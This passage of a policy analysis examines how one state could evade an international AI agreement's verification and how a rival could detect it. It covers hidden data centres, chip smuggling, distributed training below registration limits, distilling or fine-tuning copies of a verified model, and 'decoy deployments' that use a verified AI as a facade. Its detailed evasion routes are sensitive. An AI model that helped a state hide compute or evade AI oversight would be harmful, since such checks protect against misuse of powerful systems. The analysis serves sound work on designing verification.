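Scher and Thiergart also like the idea of restricting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside it but only a slow link to the outside, which could carry questions and answers but not the much larger data flow a big training run needs. This would prevent large-scale secret training at the site, but A could still run a second model there once it had the weights.

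The outlook for verification at declared sites is fairly good. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

### Looking for the building

Undeclared sites are harder. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well detection methods work as a site gets smaller, and concluded that finding hidden sites is the part of an agreement most likely to fail. The last column of the table below applies the 40 percent rate from the example above.

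| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | Cooling visible from above | Known data centres worldwide with at least this much power | Possible work in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual for a small building | 335 to 1,325 | 6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
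| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | 6 × 10^23 FLOP |

B can use satellites without A's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test, it recognised all the data centres above 10 megawatts but none of the smaller ones. This is a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

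But nobody was trying to hide those data centres. Wasil and colleagues think infrared images are particularly promising because the heat from computers is hard to mask, but they note that a state could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easily an undersea data centre could be detected, and that it is unclear whether one could be large enough to train a leading model. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, but they don't think B could rule one out.

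Electricity records can help B find hidden computers because AI chips draw nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. To get these records, B would also need cooperation from A's electricity companies or spies inside them, and A could avoid the public grid by putting the computers in a power plant.

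### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. The chip supply chain depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and follow them to a registered data centre. Unlike satellite surveillance, this works equally well for small and large sites.

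Future chips could also help to prove where they are. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. The main danger is that A extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from somewhere else. Existing chips lack the feature, and Rahman notes that owners can't add it to many of them.

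Those existing chips are the largest gap in any tracking system. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but had located the data centres for only 15 percent of them. They expect further work to trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, and suggest that about a million would still be unaccounted for.

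The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the group's plan for a US-China agreement. The group estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project with the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. But B has reason to worry long before that. Of 20.2 million chips, 1.5 percent is about 300,000, and if they were as fast as H100s, they could do 10^26 FLOP in ten days. A could use a model trained with that much compute to plan cyberattacks or advise its war cabinet.

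### What smuggling shows

The best evidence on how well chips can be tracked comes from America's restrictions on selling them to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counted public allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It estimated the true total at 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

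To estimate the total, Epoch AI had to assume what share of smuggling is detected. It used a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, influenced partly by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This is the closest published figure to a detection probability for hidden chips, and it is mostly an educated guess. If B also had a 25 percent chance of finding a secret system, the harm to A from exposure would have to be more than four times the system's value to deter A from building it.

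Smugglers have also been accused of deceiving inspectors. American prosecutors charged three employees of the server maker Super Micro over a scheme to send at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that the group allegedly used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes relabelled goods, companies that appeared legitimate and transit points in Southeast Asia. Officials have hidden tracking devices in some shipments, but BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China* reports that buyers in China expect and search for them.

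Some of this trade has shown up in paperwork. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. B could find such a mismatch without visiting either country. Procurement contracts can reveal much smaller purchases. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in six and a half months of contracts from Chinese universities and research institutes. The buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products, which made them harder for American regulators to spot.

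Analysts can also estimate a country's total computing power and look for a surplus. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates for China, one made by counting chips and the other by adding up the work its AI industry does. They came to 2.7 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The estimates are close for such rough methods, but the difference of 100,000 is enough for a very large secret data centre.

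B should be cautious about applying this evidence to A. The smugglers had to get chips across borders while the American government looked for them. If A's government wanted to hide chips, it could falsify its own customs records, or take chips from a factory on its own territory before anyone counted them. Banks can flag suspicious purchases by private companies, but A could pay through shell companies or from a secret defence budget. Inspectors in the factories would make hiding chips harder if they arrived before A had built up a stock.

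### Training across many small sites

A rival might not need a large building. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange data after every step, so developers keep them close together on very fast links. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. The sites exchange so little data that ordinary internet connections are enough.

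Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate what A could achieve in this way. In the simulation, every site stays below the size at which MIRI's proposed treaty would require registration, and training takes up to two years. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million to pass 10^24 FLOP, the treaty's limit; $31 million to pass 10^25, a threshold in the EU's AI Act; and $3.8 billion to pass 10^26, the threshold in a California law.

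The larger models would be much worse than those figures suggest. Small sites have too little memory for a large model, so the developer gives a small model far more training than it can use well. In Rahman's simulation, training with 10^25 FLOP produced a model about as good as one given 6 × 10^24 FLOP of well-planned training in a single data centre. With 10^26 FLOP, the equivalent was only 2 × 10^25, so A would waste about four fifths of its computation.

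These figures are also heavily extrapolated. The largest published model trained with these methods used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the top case. Rahman thinks the main finding is robust, but that the exact numbers above 10^26 FLOP are substantially uncertain. The simulator assumes the developer has enough good training data, which may not be true at the top of the range.

The result is awkward for MIRI, because its treaty was already the strictest proposal Rahman considered. The treaty would require registration of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that this rule already covered chips in different places working on the same job. But if inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny any connection to the others, and the site would be legal on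 its own.

MIRI has therefore added a second limit, which would also require registration for any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This makes it harder to evade registration with chips that have a lot of memory for their speed, which suit an evader best. According to Rahman, the evader would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 model would cost roughly half as much again. In its own summary, MIRI says the change "nearly doubles" the cost for frontier-scale models. Ordinary research workstations would still be exempt.

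Rahman also recommends a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, and *challenge inspections* (short-notice visits to suspicious sites). Limiting internet speeds would impose an extreme burden on everyone else, and monitoring traffic would probably fail because the sites exchange little data and can encrypt and disguise it. Rahman rates several of these measures as highly effective against private groups, but none as more than moderately effective against a state.

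A developer could also split a job among rented computers. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect this. Detection would help against a private company, but A's government could use machines it owns.

Challenge inspections have a good precedent in the 18 a year that the United States and Russia conducted at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. But if A had one hidden site among 10,000 plausible buildings, 18 random visits would have about a 1 in 550 chance of finding it, so inspectors would need a tip. If A's computers were spread across a network of sites, finding one site could expose the rest. Rahman advises inspecting several suspected sites at once, because training can continue after one is lost.

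### Running the hidden system

A also has to run the second system, and the compute this takes could reveal it. According to Rahman, the compute that commercial developers use to run a model over its lifetime is generally within a factor of ten of what they use to train it. But they serve millions of people, while A's hidden system might serve a few dozen and so could need far less compute to run.

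Suppose the second system takes up two terabytes, like M. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold it, drawing about 25 kilowatts. If the second system uses 100 billion weights per token, at two operations each, then reading a 100,000-token briefing and writing a 10,000-token reply takes about 2 × 10^16 operations. The 25 chips could do this in a few minutes, with most of the time spent writing the reply one token at a time. If each weight were stored in 4 bits, seven chips would be enough, which is below both of MIRI's registration limits.

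A secret AI workforce would need more computing power. Ten thousand copies, each writing 50 tokens a second, would perform 10^17 operations a second. If the chips ran at 10 percent of their top speed, a reasonable guess for this kind of work, A would need about 1,000 chips and a megawatt of power. This workforce might be enough for a sustained cyber campaign. The site would have the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital.

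A may not have to train a second model in secret either, because it could finish one before the agreement began and keep the weights on a disk. If METR's trend continues, that model would soon fall behind, but for the first year it might be as good as M or better. Better algorithms will also reduce the compute A needs to build a replacement. Satellites and power meters are of little use at this scale, so B has to rely mainly on people who know about the system.

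### People who know

Whistleblowers can reveal a system of any size. America's financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their tips. Three people's reports that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money led to a $415 million settlement in 2016, and the three shared $83 million. A similar scheme for AI would work best against projects that need many staff.

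If each person on a project has an independent 0.5 percent chance of talking in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 10 percent for a team of 20 and 92 percent for a team of 500. A network of hundreds of small sites would need many technicians, but a handful could look after 25 chips in a basement.

But people's decisions aren't independent. A government can choose loyal staff, watch them all and threaten their families. Wasil and colleagues point out that it can also physically stop employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial answer. B could check several people's accounts for contradictions, but well-prepared witnesses can lie consistently. B's intelligence agencies can also recruit sources and intercept messages without A's consent. According to Baker and colleagues, such evidence is harder for third parties to verify, so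 B might learn of the second system and still struggle to convince other countries that A had cheated.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a state can keep such a secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons, which took effect in 1975 and provided for no routine inspections. At about the same time it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose institutes did real work on vaccines and medicines and also developed weapons. Satellite photographs of the buildings could not show what the scientists inside were growing.

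In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outside experts disagreed about the cause for years. The turning point came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Soviet officials still denied the programme when American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, about 17 years after the treaty took effect.

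Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, although many knew only a small part of what it did. If even 10,000 had understood its purpose and each had a 0.5 percent chance of talking each year, there would have been about one leak a week. But it took more than 14 years after the treaty came into force for a senior insider to give the West a detailed account. An AI agreement with inspections should expose violations sooner than that treaty, which had none. However, A's second system could need far fewer people than Biopreparat did, and B might have only a year or two to find it.

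## How fast do better algorithms shrink the compute a hidden system needs?

While B searches for a hidden system, the compute needed to build one of a given ability falls each year, because developers keep finding better training methods and better data. This improvement is usually called *algorithmic efficiency*, and researchers measure it by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, such as a certain score on a test.

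Suppose the compute needed halves every *h* months. After *t* months it is

C(*t*) = C_0 × 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where C_0 is the amount needed today. If *h* is 8 months, four years contain six halvings. A task that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then need 10^26 / 64, or about 1.6 × 10^24. To finish it in six months, A would need about 16,000 H100s today and about 250 in four years, if the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed.

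The result depends heavily on *h*. If *h* is 18 months, A would still need 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in four years, or about 2,600 chips. If *h* is 3.6 months, A would need 10^22 FLOP, which two chips could supply. Both values of *h* come from estimates published in 2026.

### Why the estimates disagree

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted an equation relating performance to compute and date, using more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent range of roughly 5 to 14 months. This estimate is historical, because the data end before developers began training models to reason at length. It also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver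 of AI progress*, written by the paper's lead author, calls that assumption clearly false and cites a critic who thinks true progress could be as much as nine times slower.

A simpler method is to pick a level of ability, find the successive models that reached it with record-low compute, and draw a line through them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) did this for models from 2023 to 2025. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave the 60 in the title. MIRI forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the result depended mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for poor methods with huge amounts of compute, which would make any line starting from those models fall steeply.

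That objection is fair if the 60 is taken as a measure of scientific progress, but B's problem is closer to the one MIRI measured. A second system has to catch up with M, and if A trained M wastefully, the second system could need far less compute than A used.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead ran experiments, removing known improvements from small models to see how much compute each had saved. Together, these improvements saved less than a factor of ten. Larger gains appeared only as they scaled the models up. The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, needed about 8 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute that notable models used in 2023, they estimated that all the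 improvements since 2012 had reduced the compute needed 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the total reduction might be only 20-fold.

If the gains from better algorithms are smaller at smaller scales, the halving formula underestimates the compute a small hidden project needs, because each halving moves the project to a scale where the improvements help less. This should reassure B only a little. A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would be about a hundred times larger than the 2023 models in that comparison, so it would already be large enough to benefit from the gains. The results are also extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million weights.

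Better data may matter more than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes 3.7-fold. Overall efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, so the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 18 months. Patel and Han say their figure is low because their runs were small, their tests were easy, and they left out synthetic data, which is training text written by other models.

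Epoch AI's best guess, from February 2026, is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year, counting improvements in the later stages of training. Its 80 percent range is 2 to 50 times, and it describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy".

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Halving time | FLOP needed in four years for a 10^26 task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
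| Patel and Han | Small training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 18 months | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known improvements, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large models | 2.1 | 11 months | 5 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | Published models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 8 months | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all stages of training | 10 | 3.6 months | 10^22 |
| MIRI | One-year forecast for catching up | 20 | 2.8 months | 6 × 10^20 |

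The last two rows extrapolate short-run rates over four years, and nobody has shown that such rates can last that long. But B can't rely on the first row either. For the next year or two, a gain by a factor of 2 to 10 a year seems a reasonable range to prepare for.

### AI that speeds up AI research

All of these figures describe research done mostly by people. In autumn 2026 METR studied how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up the company's work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of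 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's measure covers every kind of progress, including from more compute, so it doesn't translate directly into *h*. If algorithmic progress alone doubled in speed, *h* would fall from 8 months to 4, and four years from now the 10^26 FLOP task would need 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 1.6 × 10^24.

Whether the speed-up continues depends partly on how much compute the research uses. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments will hold AI researchers back, but that the shortage could still slow them later. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A LessWrong reply called this false because developers first tried the three largest advances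 at tiny scale, though the versions in use today probably rely on bigger experiments.

A hidden project may not need to run its own experiments. Most of an AI company's compute goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and A's companies can run them openly at declared sites. The hidden team then needs only the results. Rival companies take months to reconstruct each other's methods, but a government could order its own companies to hand over their methods.

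### Matching M or being good enough

Greater compute efficiency helps M's developers as well as the hidden team. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys a better model, so the largest spenders also advance and, if everyone has the same methods, keep their lead.

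Suppose A's hidden project has a hundredth of the compute that went into M. If the agreement freezes M, the access effect helps only the hidden project. It could match M after about four and a half years if the compute needed halves every 8 months, or after two years if it falls tenfold a year. If A keeps replacing M with models trained on ever more compute, the hidden project never catches up, because both benefit from the same improvements. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a hidden project with a fixed stock of chips would fall another factor of four behind each year, whatever *h* is. This is another argument against a long freeze.

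But A's second system may not have to match M. Pilz and colleagues note that many tasks have a ceiling, beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Advising a cabinet on a blockade may be such a task, since ministers can take in only so much advice in the time they have. A model somewhat worse than M could still run that war well. For this use the access effect matters most, and it leaves B worse off every month because a good enough hidden system needs less and less compute.

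The ceiling is less of a problem for B in cyberattacks, because the target keeps improving too. B could use its best models to find and fix weaknesses before A's smaller model exploits them, as Pilz and colleagues recommend. They warn that this defence may fail in fields such as biotechnology, where attack could be much easier than defence even if the defender has the better model. So B should worry about a hidden system well before it could rival M, and how early depends on what A wants to use it for.

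### Starting from M itself

A already has M, so it can get a second system with much less compute than training one from scratch would take. It can copy M's weights to another machine and fine-tune the copy until the copy's goals suit A.

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lets anyone do training runs below 10^22 FLOP without oversight. At six operations per weight for each token, and with 100 billion weights in use, that is enough to train on about 17 billion tokens, far more than a typical fine-tuning run needs. The draft sets a stricter limit for changing an existing model, 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^24, and applies it to all further training of models that predate the treaty. The training used to alter M could still stay below both the 10^22 and 10^23 limits.

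Memory is a bigger obstacle. Adjusting all of M's trillion weights at once takes roughly 16 bytes per weight, which would fill about 200 H100s. Training a LoRA adapter on a compressed copy would need fewer than 16 H100s, so A could stay below MIRI's limits on undeclared chips as well.

A also wouldn't need many engineers who might talk. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that one OpenAI model post-trained another on its own, from a fairly vague instruction. A could perhaps use M to develop M's replacement.

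A could also train a smaller model on M's answers, a method often called *distillation*. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller Qwen models on answers from its R1 model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, the 32-billion-weight Qwen model 62.1 percent and the 1.5-billion-weight one 33.8 percent. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably reduces compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but not tenfold. It doubts that a distilled model a hundred times smaller than the original could keep all of the original's abilities.

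Epoch AI adds that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. If M answers 200,000 questions a day at 1,000 tokens each, it produces that many in 20 days of ordinary work. Training a student model with 32 billion weights on those tokens would take under 10^21 FLOP. The student would be easier to hide than a copy of M because it could run on a single chip. Third countries could also distil M if it serves the public. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of training on Claude's answers.

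A can download an open-weight model as the student's starting point. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and its *Data Insights* puts the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months. If a downloaded model is good enough for A's purpose, A needs no secret training run.

Part of the difficulty is that a student's training compute is usually counted without its teacher's. A treaty could add the teacher's compute to the student's total, and any model trained on M's answers would then immediately exceed the limit. This rule would make A's second system clearly illegal and help B accuse A if the system were discovered, but it wouldn't make the training easier to detect.

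Compute thresholds are therefore useful mainly against a second system that is better than M or that A builds without M's help. B has no comparable protection against an altered copy of M. B could ask A to keep every copy of M's weights in monitored rooms, but A trained M and could have hidden a copy on a disk years earlier.

### Lower limits and fewer chips

To keep a training limit tied to the same level of ability, A and B would have to lower it as fast as algorithmic efficiency improves. MIRI's draft treaty would let the head of its agency change the thresholds at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless a council of states approved it.

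Neither government knows how fast the limit should fall. If it drops threefold a year while efficiency improves tenfold, after three years it is about 37 times too high. If it drops too fast, it soon covers harmless work. At a tenfold yearly cut, a limit of 10^24 operations reaches 10^22 in two years, and sixteen H100s can perform that many in 18 days. Inspectors would then be dealing with university departments and small firms. The two sides would do better to retrain some reference models every six months, measure how much less compute the training takes, and adjust the limit to match, although the result would reflect only the methods they knew about.

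A cap on chips is easier to check than a cap on training, and it also restricts experiments and heavy use of a finished model. MIRI's draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s undeclared. Running for two years at 40 percent of their top speed, these could do about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is one 250th of what the 10^26 task needs. Better algorithms would close that gap in about 12 years at Patel and Han's rate, 5 years at Ho and colleagues' rate, and less than two and a half years at Epoch AI's. So a cap gives B time, but B can't tell how much.

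A permanent list of monitored chips would not be enough either. MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification notes that most ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards are too weak to need monitoring now, but that states will have to revise what counts as AI compute as algorithms improve. The number of chips needed to run a system may also fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms for running models improve about threefold a year. If the number of chips needed fell at the same rate, a system that needs 25 today would need about three in two years.

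### Policing ideas

MIRI's draft treaty would also slow algorithmic progress by restricting research that makes frontier models more capable or cheaper to develop. It would restrict research on distributed training, on forms of AI other than machine learning and on better AI chips as well. The treaty's agency would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Under *Article IX*, inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and live, and be stationed in organisations that used to do AI research. The article's notes cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with the money to build a frontier model. Inspectors could plausibly monitor a group that size.

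Policing everyone else is much harder. If data have contributed more than algorithms, the ban has to cover ways of collecting and filtering text, as MIRI's definition does, and many ordinary programmers do that work. A new method can fit on a page, so inspectors would have nothing like a chip or a building to look for. Once AI models do much of the research, inspectors would also learn less from watching 150 people. A could keep its secret team working while B's scientists obeyed the law.

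In the United States, such a ban might also violate the constitutional right to free speech. The nearest precedent is the "born secret" rule, under which some nuclear information is classified from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule was lawful. MIRI has called a ban on AI research "controversial and normally a bad idea", though it thinks the danger justifies one.

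Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if most improvements help only in very large training runs, a firm cap on run size already prevents much of the benefit, so a research ban adds less. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose compute kept growing, but would have doubled only every 13 months for a developer held at 10^18 FLOP. If governments restrict only research and let compute grow, the ban will probably fail, because the gains become too obvious to miss. At today's scale, for example, even a badly built Transformer would easily outperform an LSTM.

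Forethought admits that the evidence is weak for the later stages of training, which have produced much of the recent progress. If those gains also work at small scale, a fixed compute cap would quickly become less effective, and MIRI's case for controlling research would be stronger. Even then, a ban on research would not stop A from making an altered copy of M, because the methods for doing so are already public.

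## How could a verified AI be a facade for decisions made elsewhere?

Even if B has checked M's file, approved every update and searched for hidden chips without finding any, M may not be deciding anything. In a *decoy deployment*, a verified AI is running but doesn't make the decisions it appears to make. For example, A might say that M sets its policies and let B audit M's answers every day, while ministers or another AI actually set them.

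Every check on M's weights could still pass, because hashes, attestation and reruns don't show what happens to M's answers after they leave the data centre. A doesn't have to forge a record or alter M, so there may be no technical trace for B to find.

B would have to judge by what A does. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests in a similar way. From 2008 the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the full pollution controls during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The cars passed laboratory tests for years before a team from West Virginia University measured emissions from a few of them on ordinary roads and published the results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical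 faults for more than a year before it confessed. The tested engine wasn't strictly a decoy, because the same engine ran on the road, but B also needs evidence from outside the inspection. It can compare M's recorded advice with A's conduct.

That comparison is slow. If M advises on a dozen grave decisions a year and A follows its advice on all 36 over three years, B can be 95 percent confident only that A departs from M's advice on less than about 8 percent of such decisions. Even that record may overstate M's influence, since the ministers may have wanted to do the same things anyway. B learns most when M's advice is unwelcome. If M advises A to leave a reef that the prime minister has sworn to keep, and A leaves, M probably has some real power.

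### Another AI decides

A could show B one model and give the serious work to a stronger one. Meta did something similar in April 2025 with LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta announced a score that put its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, second in the ranking. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, as a note in the announcement acknowledged, but Meta had released a different version for download. LMArena complained that Meta should have made this clearer, and it published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The released version later ranked 32nd. Outsiders could check the released version because anyone could download it, but B can't download whatever A's war cabinet uses.

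The stronger model could come from an AI company rather than a secret government project, because AI companies use models internally before they release them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In July 2025 it announced that an unreleased model had solved that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard, and said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for many months. On METR's latest trend, if a company held back its best model for seven months, that model's time horizon would be nearly four times as long as that of the best public model. A's government could use such a model without building a hidden data centre, because the company's declared chips already run it.

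Regulators see little of these models. SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to write summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send them to the state's emergency office, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. The EU's AI Act mainly covers models that a company places on the market. Its explanatory notes exclude models used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights.

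Outside auditors usually have no better view. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most of their assessments rely on public information and public products. When a company gives auditors more access, it does so under a private contract and can influence what they examine and publish. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal deployment too, with access to staff and to records of how the company divides up its computing power. They warn against "abstraction errors", such as testing one component and drawing conclusions about the whole organisation. B would make this mistake if it inspected only M.

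They also propose four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the first. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. B would need the fourth level of assurance from a government, which can order its companies to keep quiet.

B has one test of its own, which is to check whether A's actions took skill that M lacks. After a cyberattack by A, B could give its inspected copy of M the same target and see whether M could have planned the operation. If M fails badly, somebody or something more capable did the planning, though the test wouldn't show whether it was another model or a talented team of people. Login records and computing bills from A's ministries would be more direct evidence, if A let inspectors read them.

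### People decide

Albania gave an AI system a ministerial title but little visible power. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced the system, Diella, as a cabinet minister that would "manage and award" all public tenders, according to Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption*. Rama said this would make tenders incorruptible.

DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported, however, that the official list of ministers left Diella out, and that a decree made Rama personally responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Albania's constitution allows only natural persons in the cabinet. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real part in any decision. On the government's website, it was still a smiling avatar that gave simple answers.

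The promised role then shrank. A New York Times report from January 2026, republished by Alfapress, said Diella helped people apply for government services online and would "soon" be able to summarise bids. In October the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said procurement would start using AI within the autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj*. On 17 November Rama presented a new procurement system in which AI will analyse risk (Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026)). Analysing risk is a much smaller role than awarding every contract, and none of these reports describes Diella awarding one. This suggests that human officials continued to make the decisions.

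AKSHI, the government agency behind Diella, reports directly to Rama, Anliker wrote in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung. In December 2025 prosecutors put the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. By August 2026 the two faced charges but had not been indicted. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency was still under investigation in September, on Diella's first anniversary. The alleged scheme didn't include the contracts for Diella's development, and nothing published shows that anyone used Diella to hide it.

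Diella could become a more dangerous facade if it starts choosing the winners of tenders. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Kayser-Bril points out that colluding over tenders is normally risky. If a program that nobody can audit chooses the winner, an official could favour a bidder by altering the code or the training data and leave no trace. The government, however, says Diella's decisions will be auditable. Kayser-Bril also recalls Ion, a Romanian "AI councilor" from 2023, whose live conversation with the prime minister turned out to be staged.

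DW's reporters learned a lot just by reading the decree. B could likewise ask whose signature makes an order lawful in A and who is accountable for it in court. B could also compare the time of an order with the time of M's answer, which would be included in the signed receipts that engineers have proposed for AI answers. If A's fleet received its sailing orders at nine in the morning and M was first asked about the matter at noon, M didn't make the decision to send the fleet.

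### M handles only small matters

A could also obey M on every decision it gives M, but choose carefully which decisions to give it. M might set the tariff on tinned fish and the repair schedule for barracks while a committee of generals decides policy on a disputed strait. M's log would contain thousands of genuine decisions that were all carried out.

To discover this, B should start from A's actions rather than sample the log, which doesn't contain the missing decisions. B could use satellites and news reports to list, for example, 40 important things that A did in a year, such as moving a missile brigade or cutting off a gas supply, and then ask to see where M considered each one. If M's log covers only six, M plays a minor role in A's decisions. If it covers all 40, the same arithmetic as before limits the missing share to about 7 percent, but only for actions that B could see. This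 check wouldn't catch a secret sabotage campaign, which would be missing from both B's list and M's log.

A could respond to this by asking M every important question just for appearances. B would then have to find out whether M's answers affected A's decisions.

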